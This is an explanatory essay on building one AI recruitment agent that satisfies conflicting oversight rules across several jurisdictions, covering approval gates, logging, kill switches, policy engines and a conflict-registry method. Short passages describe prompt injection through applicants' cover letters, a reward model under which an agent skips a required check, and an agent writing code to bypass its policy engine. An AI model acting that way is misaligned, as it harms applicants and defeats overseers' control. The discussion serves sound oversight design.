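# Designing one AI agent to meet conflicting oversight rules

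## What an agent is made of and what overseers ask of it

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions through tools, over many steps, with limited human direction. The tools are ordinary programs such as a database, an email service or a calendar. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process invoices and screen job applicants, and a company that operates in several countries would naturally want to build one agent and run it everywhere. But the authorities in those countries have different rules on when a person must approve an action, which records the company must keep, who must be able to shut the system down and where data may be stored, and obeying one rule sometimes means breaking another.

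Lawmakers wrote some of the most important of these rules before agents were widely used. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act tacitly assumes a system with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and agents fit that description badly. The Act does not include "agent" as a legal category. According to Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, its actions on the outside world and whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design matters much less, because most agents share roughly the same one.

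### A hiring agent in four places

A hypothetical multinational uses one agent for recruitment. The agent reads applications, ranks candidates, writes to them, books interviews and can reject candidates. It handles 100,000 applications a year from the EU, China, California and Singapore, or about 400 every working day.

The multinational's agent is invented, but it closely resembles a recruitment agent in Nannini and colleagues' catalogue of common agents. That agent screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews through a calendar and drafts rejection emails. Nannini and colleagues class it as high-risk under the AI Act, the class to which most of the Act's duties apply. EU lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The multinational's agent can also send the rejection emails it drafts.

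Can one agent serve all four places, and what is lost if it does?

### The loop

Everything an agent does comes from a short, repeated cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software called the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a structured request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One user request can take hundreds of passes through the cycle.

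The model never acts on the outside world directly. When the hiring agent rejects someone, the model produces text naming an email tool, an address and a message body. The candidate isn't affected until the harness runs that call, and other software can intervene before it does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this moment as its basic unit of analysis because a check here can consider the specific action together with the person on whose behalf the agent is acting and the limits of what that person delegated. A password or access token issued at the start of the job doesn't settle any of this for the particular email.

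Governments have begun to describe agents in similar terms. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media authority (IMDA), lists an agent's core components as a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools and communication protocols. Its May 2026 revision added controls and logging to the list, so the safeguards now count as part of the agent. The framework also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can choose its own way to a goal. Connecting the hiring agent to a calendar enlarges its action-space, while letting it choose whom to interview without a recruiter enlarges its autonomy. Two authorities may well agree that the agent can use the calendar but disagree about whether a recruiter must be involved in choosing whom to interview.

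### Where the controls attach

Overseers want people to keep authority over such a system. According to Surapani and colleagues, this means a person should be able to hand over a bounded task, see what the agent did with it, intervene while the work is running and contest the result afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which actions are reliably traceable, bounded and contestable from end to end.

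Permissions limit what the agent can do, and they apply in the gap just described. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents an open-source agent runtime that puts the model's request into a standard form, rejects it if it is malformed, and then allows it, denies it or asks a person. A denied request never reaches the tool. The hiring agent might be allowed to read any application and book any free interview slot, but need a recruiter's approval to reject an applicant.

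Logging happens at the same point and again after the tool has run. An agent's trace is the ordered record of everything it does in one run. In Agentao, each entry includes its kind, session, turn, time and content, and every executed call must produce entries for a permission decision, a start and an end, in that order. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, treat the audit trail as a by-product of checking, since the checking software already has all the relevant facts when it makes each decision. They add that the trail is a valuable asset that needs access limits and a retention policy. These protections matter for a hiring agent because a complete trace contains the personal details of everyone who applied.

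A stop control, commonly called a kill switch, is any means of pausing, interrupting or shutting down an agent. The loop normally ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. Anyone else who wants to end it must act through the harness, by capping the number of passes, refusing to run further calls or terminating the whole task. A stop control's effect depends on when it acts. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for building regulatory duties into agent software, places a gate before each action, a monitor during it and an auditor after it, plus a router that passes flagged cases to a person. The monitor can interrupt a call in progress, but the auditor can only prevent the next one. None of them can recall a rejection that has already reached a candidate's inbox.

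Rules chosen by jurisdiction work through the other three controls and have no separate place in the loop. They determine which actions need approval, which log entries to keep and for how long, and whose stop order counts. The software must first identify whose rules apply, and location alone does not settle that. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists several candidates, including the place where the system operates, the place where its servers are, the home of its developer or deployer, and the place where the people it affects are. For one applicant to the multinational, these could be four different countries. The AI Act also covers systems run from outside the EU if their output is used there.

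Once the software has an answer, it can look up the local version of a general rule. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proposes this arrangement for finance. Its control objectives are the same in every jurisdiction, and separate mappings translate them into the AI Act, American credit law or the requirements of British and Singaporean supervisors. If a consistency check finds a conflict, the case goes to accountable people.

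### Three places to put a rule

Suppose the multinational requires a recruiter to approve every rejection before it goes out. Its engineers can write this rule into the prompt, train it into the model, or enforce it with a policy engine, which is software outside the model that allows a proposed action, refuses it, or sends it to a person.

The easiest place to put an oversight rule is the prompt. Codex's prompt, for example, includes a message that describes the limits on files and network access and tells the model when to ask the user for permission. Kaptein and colleagues observe that an instruction of this kind makes bad sequences of actions less likely but contains no mechanism to prevent one. The weakness is worse for an agent that reads text from outsiders, because that text enters the same prompt as the rule and may contain instructions of its own, an attack known as prompt injection.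 A hiring agent is especially exposed because almost everything it reads comes from outsiders, including cover letters from applicants with an interest in the result.

Training goes deeper. Developers can reward a model for waiting and penalise it for going ahead, until waiting becomes a habit stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Besanson uses a small example to show why a penalty cannot in general do the work of a prohibition. A safe action earns 0. A risky one earns $G$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it breaks the rule and costs a penalty $M$. The risky action has the higher expected reward whenever

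$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M > 0, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad \varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}.$$

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for skipping a check and a penalty of 999 for an unlawful rejection, and skipping leads to an unlawful rejection once in 2,000 cases. The expected reward for skipping is then about 0.5, against 0 for the safe course. A system that maximises reward will therefore skip the check every time. At 100,000 applications a year, this leads to about 50 unlawful rejections.

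A penalty above 1,999 would reverse the choice here, so the argument does not show that penalties never work, and Besanson does not say it does. But developers have to fix the penalty in advance, usually without knowing how rare the violation will be, and for any finite penalty there is some rarer violation that is still worth committing. The algebra limits what one can promise from training, but it can't be used to predict how a given model will behave, because a trained language model does not maximise its reward exactly.

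A policy engine works on the action instead. Its decision takes effect at an enforcement point, usually just before the tool call, so the email can't be sent without approval, whatever the model has produced. Besanson ranks the places to put a rule, from weakest to strongest, as the prompt, the code that coordinates the agent, the tool itself, and a layer outside the agent's own process. In a simulated purchasing task, repeated over 50 random seeds, this design let through no violations of hard rules as long as the tests for them were exact. Adding errors to the tests or failures to the enforcement brought violations back, roughly in line with the errors. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small deterministic checks before tool calls can also raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because they block mistakes that would silently corrupt a database and make the task unrecoverable.

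Of the three, only the policy engine lets a company change a rule for one region without affecting the model. A trained habit is stored in weights that all regions share, so a habit trained for California also applies in Singapore unless the company trains and maintains a second model, which gives it two agents. A prompt can be varied by region without retraining, but because it is part of the model's input, a paragraph added for one region can change anything the model produces there, including how it ranks candidates, even if the paragraph is about something else. With an external engine, the company can edit a file of rules without adding them to the model's input. *ActGov* (2026) places its checks between the model and the tools in this way, and the engine in *Sapien* (2026) works with any model. Sapien's engine sets up a policy for the task, checks each proposed call and records each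 completed one. The harness also has to register one extra tool for Sapien and let it add instructions to the model's prompt.

The separation is incomplete. When Agentao denies a call, a message about the denial goes into the model's prompt. Sapien also adds the policy itself, with the reasons for each refusal, so that the model can plan around it. The same model will therefore receive different text in regions with different rules, and its later proposals may diverge. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can lead an agent to behave in ways nobody anticipated. Even though the rule holds in each region, the agent's behaviour around it still needs to be tested in each one.

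Enforcement also assumes that engineers have routed every action through the engine. This assumption can easily fail. For example, the sandbox described in Codex's prompt covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools from other sources must enforce their own limits. An agent that can write and run code might also create a way to bypass the engine's check, a problem that Kaptein and colleagues leave open.

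### One core, several configurations

The design uses four terms. An oversight regime is the set of binding rules, official guidance or contract terms by which one authority or customer supervises an agent. The hiring agent's regime in Singapore, for example, includes IMDA's framework, which is guidance. A module is a control that engineers can change for one regime without rebuilding the rest of the agent, such as the rule on whether a recruiter must review a rejection before it goes out. The common core is the model, tools and controls that stay the same everywhere. For the multinational, it would include the ranking model, the email and calendar tools and, say, a ban on writing to anyone who has not applied. A regional configuration is the common core plus the modules switched on for one place or customer. In California, the hiring agent is the core with that state's approval, logging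 and stop modules.

The design's drawbacks depend on the last term, safety guarantee, which is a claim that a stated property holds in every trace, provided that stated assumptions hold. For example, a guarantee might state that no candidate receives a rejection without a recruiter's approval, provided that every outgoing message passes through the enforcement point. Such a claim is only as good as its description of what counts as a violation. For this reason, Besanson says that SARC is not a safety guarantee. If a rule misses a class of harmful actions, the system can take those actions and still pass its audit, because the audit uses the wrong specification.

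With modules, the claim also has to be limited to a named configuration. If the EU configuration holds every rejection for a recruiter and another configuration lets rejections through, the multinational can make the promise about its agent in the EU but not about the agent as a whole.

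## Listing the requirements and sorting the conflicts

Before its engineers build any modules, the multinational needs a list of what each authority demands of the hiring agent. Each entry should include whether the demand is binding and when it takes effect, because the company has more flexibility with advice, or with a rule that starts next year, than with a binding rule already in force.

### The European Union

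Four articles of the AI Act contain most of the oversight duties. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it while it runs, which includes being able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the company that uses the system. The multinational is both provider and deployer because it builds and uses its own agent.

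The European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises the deployer's duties, which include competent human oversight, monitoring, keeping logs for at least six months and informing the people affected. According to the July 2026 text reproduced in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the overseers must be natural persons, so a second AI model checking the first would not be enough. The law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) states that when a risk appears, the deployer must also tell those concerned and suspend use of the system.

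The four articles require that competent people can step in, but none requires a recruiter to approve every rejection. The rule that comes closest to requiring approval is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which Nannini and colleagues list beside the AI Act for recruitment agents. Since 2018, it has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

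Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed the four articles without changing their wording. For hiring systems, the date they apply moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under the amended Article 111, published on EUR-Lex, a private company's system already in use by then is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly.

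A modular agent can't rely on that exemption for long. Its engineers expect to swap modules whenever a rule changes, and Article 111 gives no test for whether a new approval or logging module is a significant change. Nannini and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in telling expected adaptation from a substantial modification when an agent's behaviour drifts while it runs. The multinational would do better to plan as if the duties will apply from December 2027.

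### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued Implementation Opinions on agents on 8 May 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the sixth point divides decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make on its own. Even in the third class, users keep the right to know what the agent does and the final say over it.

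The sixth point doesn't assign particular actions to the classes, so the multinational has to. It could reserve the final hiring decision for a recruiter, require authorisation for rejections, and let the agent read applications and book interview slots autonomously. These classes match the policy engine's three answers: refuse, ask a person and allow. The final say over autonomous actions is hard to preserve when an action can't be undone. A recruiter can cancel an interview booking but can't unsend a rejection, so rejections don't belong in the autonomous class.

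The Opinions also call for traceable behaviour in key settings and for the ability to intercept and block harmful actions. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses are allowed and to apply filing requirements, testing and recalls. For lower-risk fields such as office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment and industry rules. The passage on these tiers does not mention recruitment in either group.

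The Opinions are policy, and much of their text consists of instructions to officials on what to study or develop. A national standards committee followed them on 1 July 2026 with security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents based on large models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry. The firmest duties come from an older law, the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. It lets people refuse a purely automated decision that has a major effect on them. It also requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle more than a set volume of personal data, to store that data in China.

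### California, Singapore and Britain

Two sets of California regulations matter most for the hiring agent. The state's Civil Rights Council has required employers since 1 October 2025 to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. From 1 January 2027, regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted in 2025 require companies to notify people before using automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as hiring. Companies must also let people opt out, with some exceptions.

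The privacy regulations also define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If a recruiter reviews every rejection in this way, the agent is no longer replacing a human decision and these particular duties no longer apply. The multinational can therefore comply either by providing this review or by fulfilling the duties, and its choice of approval module determines which notices it has to send.

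Singapore's framework is guidance, so nobody will fine the multinational for departing from it, but a customer could make it binding by writing it into a contract. IMDA advises companies to require human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications. A rejection email is arguably both high-stakes and irreversible. If the approval system fails, for instance because no supervisor can be reached, the framework suggests refusing the action by default. It also describes X0PA, a recruitment software company whose agents leave shortlisting and final selection to people.

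Britain is not one of the multinational's four places, but if the company considers expanding there, British data-protection law belongs in the hiring agent's list. SCL's *When AI Acts* reports the data-protection regulator's view that the law's safeguards on automated decisions apply when agents decide without meaningful human involvement. Two British documents on personal AI agents don't belong in the list, because an employer's recruitment system is a different kind of product. The first is a letter that four regulators sent to ministers on 16 November 2026. DRCF (2026), the forum through which they coordinate, describes it as an update on their work on personal AI agents and on what they expect of firms that bring such products to market. The second is DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement from two weeks earlier on how existing law applies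 to the same products.

The position at the start of December 2026 is as follows.

| Regime | Approval | Records | Stopping | Data location | Force and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Competent people can oversee and override; GDPR limits purely automated rejections | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Stop button or similar; deployer suspends use when a risk appears | No general duty to store in the EU; exports need safeguards | Binding: GDPR since 2018, AI Act duties from 2 December 2027 |
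| China | Three classes of decision, with the final say for the user; people can refuse purely automated decisions with major effects | Traceable behaviour in key settings | Interception and blocking; recalls in sensitive sectors | Local storage for critical infrastructure and large data handlers; conditions on exports | Opinions of 8 May 2026 are policy; guidelines date from 1 July 2026; data law has bound since 2021 |
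| California | Notice and, with exceptions, an opt-out if the agent replaces a human decision | Automated-decision data kept four years | Where the opt-out applies, the company stops using the agent on that person within 15 business days | No storage rule in either set of regulations | Binding: records since 1 October 2025, notice and opt-out from 1 January 2027 |
| Singapore | A person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions | Logs of actions and decisions | Refusal by default when approval fails | Exports need comparable protection | Framework is guidance; data-protection law binds |

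### A test for conflict

The entries differ almost everywhere, but a difference is a conflict only if it leaves the agent with no acceptable way to act. Let $S_r$ be the set of traces that regime $r$ accepts, and let $x$ be a situation, meaning a particular applicant, job and place. Let $J_x$ be the set of traces in which the agent does its job in that situation, so that someone considers the application and the applicant gets an answer. The test has to include the agent's job because an agent that does nothing breaks very few rules.

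If $R$ is the full list of regimes, one uniform design can serve them all only if

$$J_x \cap \bigcap_{r \in R} S_r \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } x.$$

In words, every situation must have at least one trace that does the job and that all the regimes accept. A design that takes account of jurisdiction has an easier task. It needs such a trace only among the regimes that apply together in that situation, written $R(x)$:

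$$J_x \cap \bigcap_{r \in R(x)} S_r \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Since $R(x)$ is never larger than $R$, any set of rules that passes the first test also passes the second. If the rules pass both, the multinational could use the same controls everywhere. If they pass only the second, it needs regional configurations, which modules can provide. If they fail the second for some applicant, no arrangement of modules will help, and the company has to change the job, get one of the rules changed or waived, or stop serving that case.

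Passing the test shows only that an acceptable trace exists. For the agent to behave lawfully, the software still has to identify which regimes apply and keep the agent to that trace.

Comparing regimes two at a time can miss conflicts that appear only when three or more rules apply together. Suppose one rule requires an answer to every application within an hour, another requires a recruiter to approve every rejection, and a third forbids recruiters to work at night. Without the first rule, rejections could wait until morning. Without the second, the agent could answer alone, and without the third, recruiters could work through the night. But if all three apply and an unsuitable application arrives at two in the morning, there is no lawful way to reject it within the hour.

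### Differences of degree

Differences are easiest to resolve when one rule is a stricter version of another. If regime B accepts every trace that regime A accepts ($S_A \subseteq S_B$), then an agent that obeys A also obeys B.

Approval of rejections works similarly. Suppose a trained recruiter reads each proposed rejection, looks at the application and can overrule the agent before the email goes out. That should satisfy the GDPR's limit on automated decisions, count as human involvement in California, follow Singapore's advice and give a Chinese user the final say. No single regime demands all of this, but the multinational combines the features each one requires or recommends in a reviewer. This is still a difference of degree because the combined rule is stricter than any of its parts.

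Software engineers have used this approach for years. Gordon (2013), in *The regulatory world and the machine*, proposed reducing the requirements of several jurisdictions to one "high water mark" while keeping links to the original legal text. *Requirements Engineering for Global Systems* (2019) separates requirements common to all countries from those specific to one, and treats a requirement that is a stronger version of another as a separate case. Without links to the legal text, a company won't know which controls it can loosen when a legislature relaxes the strictest rule.

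Under the strictest rule, though, reviewing 400 applications a working day at three minutes each takes 20 hours, the work of two and a half full-time recruiters. IMDA also warns that people who approve an agent's actions are prone to alert fatigue and automation bias, so adding reviews can lower their quality. A company may reasonably prefer regional settings even where one strict setting would be lawful everywhere.

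Keeping logs for four years satisfies both the EU's six-month minimum and California's four-year minimum, unless another rule sets a shorter maximum. Article 26(6), in the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces, already makes its six-month minimum subject to data-protection law, which limits how long a company can keep personal data.

Some evidence suggests that differences of degree are common. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, mapped 127 requirements from five Canadian jurisdictions and found only two potential conflicts. In one, federal rules emphasized outside review and Ontario's emphasized internal governance, and the solution was to use both. In the other, Quebec's rules covered more systems than the federal ones, and the solution was to apply the stricter rule. Neither is a conflict under the intersection test.

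Canada, however, is a favourable case. Etemad attributes the result partly to the early stage of provincial regulation and partly to deliberate harmonisation by Canada's privacy commissioners. The EU and China have made no comparable joint effort to harmonise their rules, so the count is little help in predicting how often those rules will conflict.

### Differences of place

Some rules look incompatible only because the designer is seeking one answer for the whole agent, such as a single location for its database. If the multinational is large enough for China's storage rule to cover it, keeping its only database in Europe would break Chinese law. Keeping that database in China would mean exporting every European applicant's file, which would require safeguards that the company would struggle to provide.

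But the two rules cover different people. Only Chinese law applies to an applicant in Chengdu seeking a job there, and only EU law applies to an applicant in Lyon seeking a job there. The uniform test fails and the jurisdiction-aware test passes, so the company needs two databases and a module that sends each applicant's file to the right one.

The method works only to the extent that the groups can be kept separate. If the applicant in Chengdu wants a job in Lyon, both laws may apply to the same file. The company may still be able to comply with both, because a duty to store data in China does not rule out sending a copy abroad. It could keep the original in China and export a copy by one of the routes that Chinese law allows. If none of those routes were open to it, the conflict would change from a difference of place to a contradiction.

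### True contradictions

Two rules truly contradict each other when one requires an action that the other forbids in the same case. Bias testing can produce such a contradiction. To check whether the hiring agent ranks ethnic minorities unfairly, the multinational may need to know applicants' ethnicity. The amended AI Act permits this under strict conditions in its new Article 4a (text on EUR-Lex). One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data.

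Suppose a woman in Lyon applies for a job in San Francisco, is rejected, and sues for discrimination in California. The court orders the company to hand over the complete test file, including the data on ethnicity, but Article 4a, on a plain reading, requires the company to refuse. A module can apply either rule to the file, but not both. Article 4a also requires the company to delete the data once it has corrected the bias, which may conflict with duties to keep records.

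The definition of $S_r$ covers whole traces, so a trace in which the company never collected the data breaks neither rule, because there is nothing to hand over. But Article 4a allows the collection only when bias can't be tested effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. So whenever the company may lawfully hold the file, avoiding the contradiction this way means giving up an effective test. If bias testing is part of the job, there may be no acceptable trace.

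The problem is worse because the company has to decide whether to collect the data long before it knows whether anyone will sue. A lawful trace is of little use if the company can identify it only in hindsight.

Etemad recommends easing the general tension between fairness testing and privacy with methods such as voluntary disclosure, synthetic data and outside audits of anonymized data. In an illustrative immigration scenario, 23% of people disclose their background, which is enough for only a partial analysis. These methods reduce how often the company has to hold a sensitive file, but they don't help when a court orders it to produce one it already has.

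### Disputes over who holds a control

Regimes can also require the same behavior from the agent but differ on who should be able to stop it. Suppose one authority requires the company's local office to have independent power to halt the agent, while a customer's contract reserves that power for the security team in Dublin. On an ordinary day nobody uses the control, so the trace is the same under either arrangement and satisfies both regimes. The intersection test therefore detects no conflict.

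The test misses the problem because a trace records what people did and not what they could have done. A second check is needed for the control itself. Let $A_r$ be the people who must be able to use it under regime $r$, and $B_r$ the people who are allowed to. Some group of control-holders satisfies everyone only if

$$\bigcup_r A_r \subseteq \bigcap_r B_r,$$

which means that everyone whom any regime requires to hold the control is someone whom all the regimes permit to hold it. In the example, the local office is in the first set but not the second, so the check fails.

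Many differences over control pass the check. China's Opinions give the final say to the agent's user, presumably the recruiter, while the GDPR protects the applicant. The agent can support both because they give different powers to different people. When a difference fails the check, the multinational can sometimes give each region its own switch, so that fewer regimes have a claim on each one. This turns the dispute into a difference of place. It doesn't work for something that all regions share, such as the model, because a government order to shut down the model would affect every configuration.

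### Published classifications and registries

Etemad sorts conflicts by subject instead, into four types: transparency against security, fairness testing against privacy, rival definitions of fairness, and accuracy against fairness. All four can arise within a single country. For example, two common measures of fairness can be mathematically incompatible when groups differ in their underlying rates, even for an agent that operates only in Ontario. A regional module can't resolve such a conflict. Etemad sends it to a committee that has to choose and give its reasons.

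The intersection test treats each $S_r$ as known, but lawyers may disagree about what is in it. For example, they may disagree about whether it counts as human involvement when a recruiter approves 400 rejections a day at five seconds each. If a court ruled that it doesn't, the ruling would remove those traces from the acceptable set, and a design that had passed the test would fail even though the design hadn't changed.

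A company can protect itself by designing for the strictest plausible reading of the rules. Etemad recommends much the same under the name "prudent compliance", which means satisfying every requirement that might apply, without spending effort on finding the legal minimum. This is sensible when rules differ only in how strict they are, but it fails when they contradict each other, because following one more cautiously means breaking the other.

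Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) give the most pessimistic assessment in *Who Governs the Machine?*, which compares EU, American and Chinese rules for the digital identities that AI systems use. The paper covers six areas and rates the conflict low in two, moderate in two and high in two. A high rating means that the obligations cannot be reconciled.

Neither of the two conflicts rated high is clearly a contradiction under the intersection test. One is between trade-secret protection in the EU and the United States and China's requirement to file information about algorithms. Trade-secret law mainly protects an owner against disclosure by others, so an owner that files its own secret with a regulator usually breaks no rule. A contradiction could arise if the multinational used another company's model under a contract that forbids disclosure. It might then need a different model in China, and the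 agent would no longer have the same core in every country.

The other high rating concerns laws that apply outside their own borders. When these laws overlap, $R(x)$ includes more regimes and a conflict is more likely, but two laws can cover the same applicant and still be compatible. Similarly, one of the moderate ratings concerns a possible conflict between the EU's requirement for human override and China's rule that monitoring must check content against state requirements, but a single agent could often meet both. A company has good reason to worry about all of these, but if it treats them all as irreconcilable, it may split its agent when a different setting would have been enough.

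The most useful proposal from Kurtz and Krawiecka is a conflict registry, a maintained list in which each entry records the conflicting requirements, the jurisdictions, the nature of the conflict, how the organisation is handling it and what risk remains. The hiring agent's registry would also need to record the situation in which the rules apply together, the reading of the law the company has relied on, and an example of a trace that satisfies all the rules, if anyone has found one. Engineers can work on the entries that have such a trace. If a proper search finds none, someone with the authority to do so has to decide which rule the company will follow or which service it will give up.

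Each entry also needs a review date. In April 2026, Kurtz and Krawiecka correctly gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk duties. Less than four months later, the EU had moved the date for hiring systems by sixteen months.

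## Turning legal duties into software requirements: the experience of privacy by design

The multinational's list contains phrases such as "competent human oversight" and "traceable behaviour", which engineers cannot program as written. Privacy engineers have struggled with the same kind of problem for more than fifteen years under the name privacy by design, and researchers have measured some of the results.

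### Seven principles and one article

As Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, Ann Cavoukian promoted privacy by design. Her paper *Privacy by Design* sets out seven principles: prevent privacy problems before they happen, make privacy the default setting, embed it in the design, keep full functionality, protect data throughout its life, keep operations open to independent checks, and respect the user. Privacy by default means that people who do nothing keep their privacy. Embedding means that privacy is part of the architecture and is "not bolted on as an add-on, after the fact".

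Privacy commissioners recommended privacy by design as an international standard in 2010, according to Alshammari and Simpson (2016), in *Towards a Principled Approach for Engineering Privacy by Design*. The EU made it a legal duty in Article 25 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). The article requires a company to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" both when it plans how to process personal data and while it processes them. By default, the company may process only the data it needs for each purpose. This limits how much it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them.

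Article 25 names only one measure, pseudonymisation, and gives it as an example. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, confirms that this is deliberate. Its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) require no particular technique, but the measures a company chooses must work, and the company must be able to show that they do. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, criticises Article 25 for unclear methods, weak incentives and a failure to address the people who build systems.

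Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz had made a similar complaint about the principles themselves in 2011. In *Engineering Privacy by Design*, a summary of that work, Diaz calls the principles vague and says they leave many questions open for anyone building a system. An engineer who reads "respect for user privacy" still doesn't know whether to add a consent screen, encrypt a column or delete a field.

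### Starting from the data

Their answer was to begin with data minimization, which means working out which data the purpose needs and then designing the system so that nobody receives more. Diaz gives two examples with opposite results. In an electronic petition, the provider needs to see the votes but not who cast them, so the design hides identities. In a road-toll system, the operator has to know whom to bill, so the design hides where people drove. A device in the car could add up the charges and send only the total.

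The same exercise works for the hiring agent. The model can rank candidates by their experience without seeing their names, photographs or addresses, and the email tool needs the address but not the CV. A field that a tool never returns stays out of the prompt and the trace, so the company has no copy there to protect, export lawfully or delete on request. This makes minimization especially useful to a company under several oversight regimes, because most of their rules on storage and transfer apply only to data the company holds.

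### What it cost to change existing databases

The data that remain need controls. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems*, Shastri, Banakar and colleagues (2019) measured how adding them affects widely used databases. They read the GDPR strictly and derived five features: timely deletion, logging of every operation, encryption, detailed access control, and indexes for finding records by purpose or person. Each piece of personal data also needs up to seven labels, including its purpose, its expiry date and any objection to automated decisions. An approval module for the hiring agent could read the objection directly from the label.

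Shastri and colleagues modified the in-memory database Redis, the popular relational database PostgreSQL, and an unnamed commercial product. The work took only two person-months in total, with about 120 lines of code for Redis, 30 lines of scripting for PostgreSQL, and mostly configuration for the commercial product, but it slowed all three systems substantially. On standard workloads, Redis ran five times slower, PostgreSQL twice as slow, and the commercial product two to three times as slow. Logging was the main cause. It cut throughput by about 70% in Redis and 30–50% in the others, because recording every access turns each read into a read followed by a write. Encryption and expiry checks each reduced throughput by 10–20%.

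Storage grew by a factor of 3.5 in Redis and 5.95 in PostgreSQL, but those figures depend heavily on the test data. Each record held 10 bytes of personal data and 25 bytes of labels, which already gives a factor of 3.5. The same labels would enlarge a CV of 100,000 bytes by 0.025%. The slowdown wouldn't matter much to the multinational either, because if each of 400 daily applications produced 250 log entries, the database would write a little more than one entry a second.

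Redis's handling of expiry dates is a better warning. The standard version already had an expiry feature, so it would have passed a checklist. But it looks for expired records by sampling 20 at a time and pauses if it finds fewer than five, so it pauses more often as expired records become rarer. Redis took nearly three hours to erase about 25,000 expired records from a database of 128,000. Shastri and colleagues made it scan the whole list instead, which cut the delay to less than a second for up to a million records.

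The slowdowns are consistent with the EDPB's warning that late changes to a design can be difficult and expensive, but they don't prove it. Shastri and colleagues didn't try to optimize the modified databases, and they had no database designed for the GDPR from the start to compare them with.

### What developers do with a privacy duty

In *Sorry for bugging you so much* (2025), Horstmann, Hong and colleagues gave 30 professional developers in Germany a health app and asked them to write code for three tasks: deleting a user's account, letting doctors search past treatments, and emailing advertisements to users. The instructions for ten developers did not mention privacy. Another ten were told to comply with privacy rules, and the last ten were told the same and could also consult a privacy expert by chat. Of the 90 possible solutions, 11 fully complied with the GDPR, with one from the first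 group, three from the second and seven from the third. Only four of the ten developers who could contact the expert did so, and the groups are too small for a reliable estimate of how much access to the expert helped.

Deletion went especially badly. Twenty-five developers removed the user from the live database, but only three handled the backups properly, even though their previous task had been to repair the backup function. Ten developers mentioned in interviews that backups had to be included, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the failures. One developer deleted every backup, which removed the user's data but also left everyone else's data unprotected against loss.

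*A Scoping Review and Guidelines on Privacy Policy's Visualization* (2026) reports more generally that developers find legal language too abstract to apply and often regard privacy as a secondary task. Employers may influence how developers approach privacy. *From Regulation to Engineering* (2026), which surveyed 156 American developers in 2020, identifies an organisation's "privacy climate" as a link between regulation and engineering work, but leaves open which practices create a good one.

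Concrete rules seem to work better. Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, turned data minimization into 31 coding guidelines for Android apps, such as retrieving only the fields a feature needs and requesting a permission only when the user opens the feature. Automated checks of 9,875 popular apps found at least one warning sign in 76% of them, although a warning sign is not necessarily a legal breach. Liao and Xing also had three AI models and a coding tool write code for 30 scenarios. Each produced between 46 and 59 risky instances without the guidelines and none with them.

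The guidelines and the definition of "risky" come from the same catalogue of patterns, which makes that zero less impressive. The result still shows that a coding model can follow a privacy rule once someone has made it specific. By contrast, most solutions in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment were non-compliant despite a general instruction to comply.

### From a duty to a test

Redis had an expiry feature, and the developers' health apps could delete an account, but in both cases the data survived. Both would still have met a requirement that the feature exist. Compliance questionnaires have the same weakness. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied questionnaires about nine AI systems and found that they often record that a requirement is unmet without identifying the technical fault. For example, two systems may fail the same accuracy requirement, one because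 it has no measure of accuracy and the other because it measures accuracy but has never set an acceptable level.

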